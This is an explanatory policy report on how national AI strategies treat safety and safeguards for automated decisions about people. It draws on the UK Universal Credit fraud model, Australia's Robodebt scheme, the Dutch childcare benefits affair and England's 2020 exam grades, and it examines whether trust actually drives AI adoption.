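# Safety and Safeguards for AI-Based Decisions in National AI Strategies

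## What do governments mean by safety and safeguards in AI decisions?

Public bodies and private firms use computer systems to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job, a school place or a visit from an investigator. This is called automated decision-making, which means that a computer system makes a decision about a person or does a substantial part of the work. Some of these systems learn from data and count as artificial intelligence (AI) under any definition, while others apply rules written by programmers. National AI strategies are governments' published plans for developing, using and governing AI. In them, governments promise that automated decisions will be safe and name safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or correct wrong or unlawful decisions. The usual safeguards are human oversight, testing and accountability.

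### One claim, from data to letter

A request for an early benefit payment in the United Kingdom shows where such measures can apply. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants wait some weeks for their first payment. Those who cannot wait may ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance of up to the full estimated amount of that payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment*. Before paying an advance, the department uses a model to score the request for risk of fraud. The tool's official public record, the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes it as a "supervised machine learning classifier". "Supervised" means that the model was trained on past cases whose outcomes the department already knew.

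A graphic in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) breaks the process into six steps. An algorithm searches personal data from past claims for patterns that correlate with fraud or error. The resulting model scores new claims. A member of staff reviews claims with high scores, and the department pauses payment in the meantime. If a claim looks correct, the reviewer releases the money. If not, the reviewer sends the claim for further investigation. The outcome of the review then goes back into the algorithm. At the end of the process, the claimant receives a letter or, nowadays, a message in an online account.

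Officials can start preventing wrong decisions before they put a model into use. If investigators looked harder at one group of claimants than at others, the records will show more fraud in that group, and a model trained on those records will flag its members more often. Officials can check the data for this problem, test the model on cases with known answers, and study in advance whom it could harm, which is called an impact assessment. They can also decide not to use the model.

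The official who opens the flagged file is the safeguard at the moment of decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives a working definition of human oversight in which at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS, which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, considers this real-time stage the most important because the person can still step in before the output takes effect. That is only partly true of Universal Credit advances, because the payment is already on hold when the official starts reading. Even claimants whom the official clears have gone without the money while waiting, and BBC News' *Universal Credit* describes advances as interim payments for people in urgent need.

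Other safeguards apply after a decision is made. The claimant can read the reasons, ask for a correction and in many cases appeal, but this depends on a clear and accurate decision letter. Letters about Universal Credit decisions in general often fall short. *You reap what you code* (2023), from the British charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), found inadequate reasons, inconsistent notification and inaccurate accounts of appeal rights. The department can also check the system as a whole. In its fairness assessment, it compares the model's effects on groups with protected characteristics and weighs any disparity against the size of the fraud risk and the delay to claimants.

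Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's most senior official told MPs the model had, over three years, identified about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected, and had directly saved less than £5 million. That count excludes everyone whom the model flagged but an official later paid. It also treats the rejections as correct, and because review outcomes feed the algorithm, the model can learn officials' mistakes.

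### Fixed rules, learned models and decision support

The DWP's model learned its patterns from data. In many other systems, a programmer writes down a rule, often a formula from legislation, and the computer applies it to every case. A bad rule errs in the same way for everyone it applies to, and someone who reads the rule can find the fault. A learned model, however, can err in patterns that nobody chose and that show up only in statistics on its results.

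Policymakers nonetheless tend to put AI and other automated decision-making under the same safeguards. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on AI, notes that automated decision-making is older than AI and need not involve it, but that both raise concerns about bias, discrimination, error, transparency and accountability. The distinction hardly matters to claimants. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used only arithmetic to raise unlawful welfare debts against people, by averaging their annual income.

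A second distinction is between systems that decide and systems that advise. In decision support, the computer produces a score or recommendation and a person formally takes the decision, as with the advances. The Senate committee counted both as automated decision-making, along with systems that make an interim assessment, guide an official through the relevant facts and law, or automate part of the fact-finding. The Canadian government uses an equally broad definition for its own departments. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a decision as partly automated whenever an officer sees a score, a recommendation or even a summary that a system has generated about the client.

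One reason for this breadth is that people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a habit called automation bias. The EDPS points out that if an official accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine made it, the decision is in effect automated. The other reason is that if the rules didn't cover advice, an agency could avoid them by having someone approve the machine's recommendations without reviewing them.

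The European Union's AI Act (2024) follows the same reasoning. It places extra duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. For these uses, the duties apply from December 2027 and include, in the European Commission's summary, risk assessment, good-quality data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) gives several examples that closely resemble the British case. A system that only recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk. So is a system that only flags sickness-benefit applications for a human to check for fraud, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. The Commission treats the delay as an effect on access to the benefit, whatever the human reviewer decides.

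Coverage this broad needs a lower limit, or even simple spreadsheets would require an impact assessment. Canada excludes systems that apply a clear legal criterion without judgment, such as a minimum age of 18. The Commission's limit is harder to identify. Under its draft, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claimant is high-risk, but one that supplies only facts, such as the claimant's age, is exempt if the handler reviews them. A tool that picks which office should handle the claim falls outside the high-risk category. These distinctions depend on how much the output influences the decision, which an agency may not know until it has watched its staff use the system for a while.

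### Two meanings of safety

So far in this report, safety has meant the absence of harm from wrong decisions about people. National strategies also use the word when discussing the hazards of the most capable AI models, such as their possible use in cyberattacks, and often cover both topics in the same chapter.

Australia's National AI Plan uses the clearest labels. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, separates "upstream AI risks" from "downstream AI harms". Upstream risks come from what models can do and how developers build and train them. Downstream harms are what happens to people once a system is in use. The country's new AI Safety Institute will work on both. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate, and Australia's has no such power. It will produce technical research on upstream risks and advise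 existing regulators on downstream harms, but those regulators will remain responsible for their own sectors. A person wrongly refused a loan or a benefit would therefore look to those regulators and to existing law.

The Australian terms, upstream and downstream, do not exactly match the two meanings of safety, because they describe stages in a chain of causes. In a model that assesses benefit claims, for example, biased training data is an upstream fault and a refused claim is the downstream harm, but people do not worry about such a model in the way they worry about the most advanced systems.

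*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), known as "AI for All", combines several meanings of safety. Its first chapter calls safety "the most fundamental form of trust" and warns that AI systems will make consequential decisions in hiring, lending, healthcare and public services. The chapter also includes a plan to work with the leading AI companies against cyber and national security threats from advanced systems, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Its other actions include privacy and online-safety laws, protection of elections, labelling of AI-generated content and a certification scheme for trustworthy products. Some of these could help a rejected job applicant, but none is a rule written specifically for hiring or lending decisions, although the chapter opens by citing such decisions as a reason to act.

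The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the two concerns. It classes systems as high-risk according to their use, so even a simple statistical model is high-risk if an authority uses it to judge who is eligible for benefits. Other duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, with more for those that could pose "systemic" risks because they are very capable or very widely used. Separate rules are tidier because the two concerns call for different work. Testing whether a model can help an attacker break into a power company does not show whether a fraud classifier withholds money from the wrong people. Both sets of duties can apply when a case handler consults a chatbot built on a general-purpose model.

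### Strategy, directive, statute

A promise of safety carries less weight in a national AI strategy than in other kinds of document. In a strategy, a government sets priorities, announces spending and says what it intends to do. Canada's first strategy, in 2017, was also the world's first, according to *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* by CIFAR, the research organisation that led the strategy. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) reports that Finland produced one the same year and that Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed in 2018. By 2021, the policy database it drew on held more than 620 national AI policies from over 60 countries and the EU.

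Those early plans were not necessarily about safety. Canada's provided $125 million for research chairs, three AI institutes and training, and the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists no rules on the use of AI among the first phase's programmes. Protection had become a leading priority by June 2026, when the government launched "AI for All". In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the government promises to modernise its legislation, but Parliament still has to pass the laws.

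A directive to agencies, an order from the centre of government to its own departments, is more binding but covers fewer bodies. (In EU law, a directive is instead legislation that member states must turn into national law.) The standard example is again Canadian, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019. Before launching a system, a department must publish an impact assessment and set up tests for unintended bias. Where the stakes are more than slight, it must tell people that a system will play a part in the decision. Afterwards it must explain the result and say how to challenge it. At the two higher of four impact levels, a human must make the final decision. If a department does not comply, the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees public administration, can take whatever measures it thinks fit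 within its legal powers. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the tax agency or any bank, insurer or private employer.

To reach those, a government needs a statute, which is a law passed by a legislature. A statute can bind companies as well as ministries, let regulators impose fines, and give individuals rights that a court will enforce. The AI Act works like a statute across the EU because it is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It binds both the provider, which develops and supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. In the British example, the DWP is the deployer, and would also be the provider if its own staff had built the model.

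Governments do not take these steps in order. Canada issued its directive seven years before its strategy, "AI for All", and its departments would have to follow the directive even without a strategy.

### The OECD principles

Governments use similar vocabulary in these documents, and much of it comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. In May 2019, the OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It contains five principles for "trustworthy AI", and the leaders of the G20 welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024. *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's account of that revision, counts 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, as having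 endorsed the principles.

Three of the principles bear most directly on decisions about people. The principle on human rights and the rule of law says that those who build and operate AI should put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". Galindo and colleagues, in their 2021 summary of the principles, give the example of "enabling human intervention where necessary". The principle on robustness, security and safety says that systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable risks. The 2024 revision strengthened this principle by stating that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The principle on accountability makes organisations answerable for the proper functioning of their systems and requires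 them to keep data, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later work out what happened. The principle on transparency adds that people harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it.

Human oversight began as a protection for rights, under a separate principle from safety. Strategies that present it as a safety measure have merged the two. That is reasonable enough when the decision affects a benefit claimant, but it helps explain why the word "safety" covers so much.

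The OECD's recommendation on AI is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet. It covers only AI, and the OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU's AI Act also uses inference to define AI. A system that only executes rules written by people does not infer in this sense, so an older benefits calculator can fall outside the Act. A Canadian department would still have to assess a similar calculator if its rules replaced an officer's judgment.

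## Which failures made safety a political concern?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used only arithmetic to raise unlawful debts, ran from 2015 to 2019 and led to a royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry. In roughly the same period, the Netherlands had a scandal over childcare benefits, and the Dutch government resigned. England had a scandal over school exam grades in 2020, and ministers abandoned the grades within a week.

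### Income averaging in Australia

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, while the tax office recorded the total that employers had paid each person over the year. Under Robodebt, the department compared the two records by computer and asked people to explain any mismatch online. If someone did not reply or could not explain the gap, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as income. If this averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department raised a debt.

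Suppose a person earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the other 13, while on benefit, and reports this correctly. Averaging assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$300, Robodebt would calculate an overpayment of A$350 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$4,550 in all, although the person owes nothing. It could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$5,005.

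This error doesn't show in the annual total, because a person who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same total as the honest claimant in the example. To tell them apart, someone has to find out when each earned the money. According to the royal commission's report, as extracted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers used to do this by examining the file and, if necessary, asking the employer. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

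Steady earners, for whom averaging would work, were rare. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the commission and described the results on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. Among people who had earnings while on the main student and unemployment payments, about 5% or fewer had a stable income over the financial year. For parents the share was 5–10%. Whiteford also recounts the case of Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half a financial year and claimed a student benefit for the other half. The department averaged her wages over the whole year. She took the government to the Federal Court, and in 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

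In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge wrote that the government had unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people under the scheme. It had collected about $751 million of this from some 381,000 of them by cutting their current benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement lets some bereaved relatives claim compensation.

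Robodebt also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The scheme saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of $565 million. That estimate only covers the period to mid-2022. In June 2026, the court approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of about $112 million from 2021.

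### Five years of warnings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which delivered its report on 7 July, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Much of the report concerns how officials and ministers kept the scheme going after they had been told what was wrong with it.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. That year the Department of Human Services also compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. Officials then removed the word "averaging" from the proposal. The version that reached Cabinet in March 2015 falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

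A pilot followed in mid-2015. About 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed, so averaging would be the normal method rather than a last resort. The commission concluded that about 60% of the planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts. A manager decided not to send the pilot's written results to the head of the department.

Outside checks also failed to stop the practice promptly. In March 2017, a tribunal ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal to a higher authority or change its practice. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme that year, officials at Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. They later supplied it with a false account of how the government had dealt with the problem. Both departments then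 cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in November 2019, after its own Solicitor-General had advised on whether this was legal.

Robodebt's averaged debts were unlawful even when officials were involved in raising them. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) partly blame the lack of human involvement, quoting the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in the online phase. But officials had been averaging incomes by hand for a year before the online system opened in July 2016, and in 2017 the minister restored a manual step before each averaged debt. One whistle-blower reported that staff were not allowed to check the computer's results against evidence that people had already supplied.

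Better AI would not have solved this problem, because the law required a person's actual earnings for a given fortnight, and a more sophisticated program could only have produced better estimates from annual totals. The department needed either payslips or a change in the law.

Individual officials have been slow to face consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, the NACC (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, welcomed the finding but doubted that victims would be satisfied without criminal referrals. The NACC cleared Scott Morrison, who had been the minister responsible in 2015 and later became prime minister.

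### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch case did involve a learned model. The tax authority paid parents a large part of their childcare costs in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to the money. In 2013 it introduced a risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes as scoring applications by their risk of inaccuracy. The model was self-learning, meaning it adjusted itself based on past cases. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system gave them no reasons for a score.

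One input was a yes/no field for Dutch citizenship. *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (DutchNews, 2021) reports Amnesty's finding that this field gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Two families with otherwise identical paperwork could therefore have different chances of being investigated. Deleting the field might not have been enough, because a model can pick up much the same information from a seemingly neutral proxy, such as a postcode that correlates with nationality.

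Parents lost money because the authority and the courts read the benefits law as all or nothing, not directly because of a high score. A parent who had not paid, or could not document, a small part of the required contribution lost the right to the whole year's benefit and had to repay all of it. For a family with two children in full-time care, a gap of a few hundred euros could lead to a debt of tens of thousands. The authority also refused many of these parents a payment plan because it had labelled them fraudsters.

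Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, and many more have since applied for compensation. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state had done the parents an unprecedented injustice. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but Rutte returned to office after the next election.

The algorithm was only part of the affair, and some of the cases date from about 2005, years before the model existed. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers about its report, describes the model as a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. The model influenced whom officials looked at, and the repayment rule determined what happened to those people. An unbiased model would have spread the same punishment more evenly across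 nationalities. A proportionate repayment rule would not have stopped the biased model from discriminating, but a family that made a mistake over a few hundred euros would have had to repay only that amount.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. Students in England would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) by Ofqual, the exams regulator. Teachers submitted a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Schools Week's *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year* reports that the teachers' grades for A levels, the exams that decide university places, were on average 12 percentage points above the 2019 results. Ofqual used a statistical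 model to lower the grades so that they would mean the same as grades from other years.

For most classes, the model used the teachers' ranking of pupils but not the teachers' grades. It started with the distribution of grades that earlier pupils at the same school had achieved in the subject, usually over three years. It adjusted that distribution if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

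Suppose a school has 20 pupils in a subject. In past years, 10% of its pupils received an A, none received the higher grade of A*, and 5% failed. If the 2020 pupils' earlier results are similar to those of past pupils, the two ranked highest each get an A, even if one is the best student the school has ever taught. The pupil ranked last fails, even if the teacher expected a pass. These pupils can't change their grades, because the grades depend on the ranking and on how past pupils performed.

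Classes with very few pupils had too little past data for this method, so Ofqual relied wholly or partly on the teachers' more generous grades. The public noticed that such classes are more common in private schools.

When A-level results came out in England on 13 August 2020, about 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Students who had lost university places protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual gave way. Each student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

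The model worked by Ofqual's standard because national results would have risen slightly on 2019, as Ofqual intended. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups overall, with larger reductions for better-off students at the top two grades and for poorer students at the lower ones. The charge that the model simply marked down the poor is therefore too strong. However, the model could not recognise an individual who differed from the school's usual pupils. Ofqual had worried about these "outliers" throughout the model's development, but they barely affected the national totals by which it judged success.

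### What the failures had in common

A department that programs a misunderstood rule into a computer harms everyone the rule covers, not just the people on one official's caseload, and it can do so before complaints accumulate. By Christmas 2016, the Australian government was sending out more than 20,000 Robodebt notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about that many files a year. In England, hundreds of thousands of students received their grades on one morning. The Dutch recoveries went more slowly, family by family, which may be one reason the scandal took so long to surface.

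In each country, the burden of proof fell on citizens. Australians had to produce payslips up to five years old, which nobody had told them to keep, and Murray and colleagues point out that people could not effectively contest a debt without them. Dutch parents had to show that their paperwork was complete, often without learning what was missing. English students could hardly prove how they would have done in exams that were never held, and only their schools could appeal.

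People also struggled to see how decisions had been made, though not always because of secrecy. Ofqual published a long and candid technical report on its model, but only on results day, when it was too late for outside statisticians to help improve the method. In Australia, the tribunal's rulings against averaging were not made public, so people who brought later cases could not find the earlier wins. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications knew little more than the parents did about how the decisions had come about.

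Staff and lawyers inside the institutions had noticed the problems. In 2017 a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority advised that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but the authority did not act on the advice for years. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Australia, warned her supervisors about Robodebt in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The royal commission found that the head had failed to engage with her concerns. More testing would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because the department already had damning test results.

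The failures differ in what would have prevented them, so a safeguard designed around any one would have missed much of the other two. Australia needed someone with the power to stop an unlawful programme. The Dutch needed to test their model for discrimination and, more urgently, to change a disproportionate rule. Ofqual's problem was harder, because no method could have given every student a reliable grade without an exam, and the choice was between inflated grades and unfair ones.

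### After the scandals

The royal commission made 57 recommendations. Two dealt with automation in general and proposed a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them. The later discussion of binding rules covers the government's response. Within weeks, Murray and colleagues argued that Robodebt held lessons for the government's consultation on safe and responsible AI, even though the scheme had involved no AI. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) called on all governments to stop using nationality and ethnicity in risk scores for fraud and crime.

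Governments have nevertheless continued to use learned models to detect benefit fraud. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, written four years after the affair, names Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia, where campaigners and investigative journalists say that such systems flag certain groups disproportionately. In Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024), Amnesty warns that Danish algorithms put welfare recipients at risk of discrimination and excessive surveillance. These serious allegations concern who gets flagged and, unlike the findings of the Australian and Dutch inquiries, do not establish how many people wrongly lost money. In the Netherlands, a commission cited the risk of discrimination in May 2026 and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare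 benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

Australia's most recent problem again involves an automated system that has not been shown to use machine learning. The targeted compliance framework penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefit. In 2024, the government began suspending the framework's most severe penalties because of IT errors and failures to apply social security policy correctly. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that some of the penalties were about to resume. The responsible department promised IT changes, better guidance and training. Advocates replied that the department had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.

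### Would people have done better?

Supporters of automation can fairly object that scandals about computers provide little evidence of how well people make the same decisions. Officials, judges and employers are also biased and inconsistent, but the press rarely reports their bad decisions because they happen one at a time.

There is strong evidence that human decisions can be biased and inconsistent. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls from employers than equivalent ones with Black-sounding names. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian asylum applicants at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success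 before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

Teachers' grading in England in 2020 is a milder example. *An analysis of grade boundary marks in A levels and GCSEs*, published by the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, calculates how far the 2019 pass marks would have had to fall to match the generosity of the final 2020 grades, most of which were set by teachers. In one case the mark for an A* would have fallen from 188 to 183, and the mark for an E, the lowest pass, from 89 to 24. The drop for an E is less serious than it looks because it affects only about half a percent of candidates. The teachers were not necessarily careless, since giving each borderline pupil the benefit of the doubt may be reasonable every time, even though some of those pupils would have done worse in the exam.

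A computer that applies fixed rules treats identical facts identically, which removes the kind of chance variation found in Miami. But consistency is only as valuable as the rule, and Robodebt consistently applied a flawed one. A hiring model trained on the decisions of the employers in Boston and Chicago could apply their preferences to far more applicants than any one recruiter sees.

A fair comparison would give the same cases to people and to the system, and judge both against an outcome that neither had determined. This is difficult in practice. If officials investigate only the claims that a model flags, nobody learns about fraud in the rest, and if a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. In 2020, England had no exam results to check either the teachers or the model against. Ofqual could try its method on 2019, which had exam results, but teachers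 had not ranked their pupils that year.

The comparison would also have to count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful payments, since the same overall error rate can hide very different harm. It should record how errors fall across groups, how long people wait, and how many wrong decisions are later corrected. Human errors vary between officials, so a second official may catch them, while a computer will repeat its error each time it runs. The human side should be staff with a realistic caseload, or staff using the system's advice if the agency plans to work that way. Experiments on human reviewers address that second case, which is a separate matter.

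The Australian department came close to such a comparison in 2014, when it looked at averaged and manually calculated debts for the same people. The manual figures were not perfect, but staff had based them on better evidence about when people had worked. On that test, the manual method was clearly better. It was also slower and more expensive, and the government's promised savings depended on abandoning it.

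## What reasons do governments give for making safeguards a priority?

In recent strategies, governments rely more on an economic argument for safeguards than on the need to avoid another scandal like Robodebt. They argue that people won't use AI unless they trust it, and won't trust it unless it is safe. Canada and Australia both make this argument central to their strategies.

Governments also give three other reasons. The EU stresses that decisions must respect people's rights. After Robodebt, Australian ministers argue that public bodies must act lawfully and explain their actions. Canada, Australia and the EU all expect clear rules to help their industries and their international standing.

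### Trust and adoption

In "AI for All", the Government of Canada calls trust the "north star" of its strategy. It reasons that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it, so protecting them will speed up adoption. The Australian Government made much the same argument in its December 2025 plan. In a later joint statement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, six Australian ministers describe safety and innovation as "complementary goals".

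Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A country gains from AI only if its people and businesses use it widely.
2. People and businesses will not use AI widely unless they trust it.
3. They will not trust AI unless safeguards make it safe.
4. Therefore, a country will not gain from AI without safeguards.

The premises imply that safeguards are necessary for adoption, but not that they are sufficient, so the governments claim more than their premises support. A country could have safe and trusted AI that few businesses have a use for.

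The claim that using AI brings economic gains is the least controversial step in the argument. Canada's government wants business adoption of AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034 and hopes to support a 3% increase in GDP, worth nearly $200 billion. However, adoption is a poor measure of benefit for decisions about people. Australia's welfare department, for example, fully adopted Robodebt and lost money on it.

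The claim that people don't use what they don't trust is doubtful. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people, ranked Canada 42nd out of 47 countries on trust in AI. Across all the countries, 54% of people were wary of trusting AI. Yet Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 66% used it regularly. In Australia, half of people used AI regularly but only 36% were willing to trust it, according to HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*.

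The researchers had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022. Over the next two years, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, while trust fell in most of the 17 countries. Canada and Australia were among the countries with the largest increases in use at work. The researchers' explanation is that people have more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, and use it for the benefits. This makes sense for someone drafting an email, who can throw away a bad draft.

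Trust could still have some effect on adoption. People in the survey who trusted AI more were also more willing to accept its use in society, and adoption might have grown even faster if trust had not fallen. Adoption could also affect trust, and the Prime Minister of Canada warned when launching the strategy that slow adoption could undermine public trust. But if using AI generally made people trust it, trust should have risen after 2022.

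The trust argument applies especially poorly to automated decisions about people, because the people affected are usually not the ones who adopt the system. Someone who needs a Universal Credit advance cannot choose a benefits office without a fraud model, and job applicants rarely have a say in how an employer sorts CVs. An agency or employer can keep using a system even if the people it scores distrust it. Those people can't simply go elsewhere as customers could, but they can sue, vote or protest, as English students did in 2020.

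### Why Canadian firms hold back

Canada's figures suggest that distrust is not the main obstacle for firms, even though the argument should suit them better because they choose whether to adopt AI. The government reports in its strategy that 78% of non-adopting firms do not see how AI benefits the goods or services they provide.

The original figure, in Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025), is slightly different. Of the two-thirds of businesses with no plans to use AI in the following year, 78.1% said it was not relevant to their goods or services. Firms could give more than one reason, but few gave reasons that resemble distrust: 8.1% mentioned privacy or security, 7.6% thought the technology was not mature enough, and 3.2% were concerned about bias.

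Canada's government says firms are waiting for someone to show them practical uses for AI, which it calls "a translation problem". That may well be right, but the same document also describes low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on adoption. A stronger privacy law won't help a firm that sees no use for AI to find one. Training and demonstrations might, and the government also plans those.

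The trust argument could still hold if some owners answered "not relevant" without ever having looked into AI, perhaps because they distrust it. The survey can't rule this out.

The government's adoption figure was out of date almost immediately. In the month of the launch, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) put adoption at 19.2%, up from 6.1% two years earlier, so use had tripled before any of the strategy's new safeguards could take effect. In this newer survey, 40.0% of all businesses called AI irrelevant to them. The earlier figure of 78% covered only firms without plans to use AI, and is equivalent to about 52% of all businesses. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real fall may be smaller than the drop from 52% to 40% suggests.

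When Statistics Canada asked businesses in 2026 what limited their use of AI, the most common limit they reported was concern about cybersecurity or privacy (13.4%), followed by cost (10.6%). These concerns were most common in information and cultural industries (30.9%), which also used AI the most (42.3%). Perhaps firms start to worry about safety once they have found a use for AI. Safeguards could help those firms use AI more, even if they do nothing for firms that see no use for it.

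Only 13.7% of the businesses that used AI had AI-based decision systems, or less than 3% of all businesses, and some of those systems presumably set prices or manage stock. Canada could reach its 60% target almost entirely with chatbots and data analysis.

### Do safeguards raise trust?

The global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG provides some evidence that trust depends on safeguards. The researchers fitted a statistical model with four influences on a person's trust in AI. The strongest, with a weight of 0.62, combined the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with the belief that governments, companies and other institutions will use AI in the public interest. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11, and worry about risks −0.08.

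The 0.62 figure probably overstates how much safeguards increase trust. The model uses answers people gave at one point in time, so it can't show whether confidence in safeguards leads people to trust AI or whether people who already trust AI assume the rules are adequate. Confidence that companies will use AI in the public interest is also very similar to trust in AI, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising.

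More importantly, the model measures belief in safeguards, and that belief may have little to do with the safeguards themselves. Most respondents knew of no law or policy that applied to AI. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, opinions on whether the rules were adequate did not change overall between 2022 and 2024, even though the EU adopted its AI Act during that time. Four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust a system with assurances such as reliability monitoring and human oversight, but it is easy to agree with that in a survey.

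Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides whom to interview. Some participants saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy. In the first study, with 128 people, the label raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. A second study, with 232 people, found that a label produced more trust if it listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by an EU expert group. In the third study, with a more representative sample of 846 people in the UK, the label raised intention by only about half a point, and the effect was similar when the AI merely recommended music.

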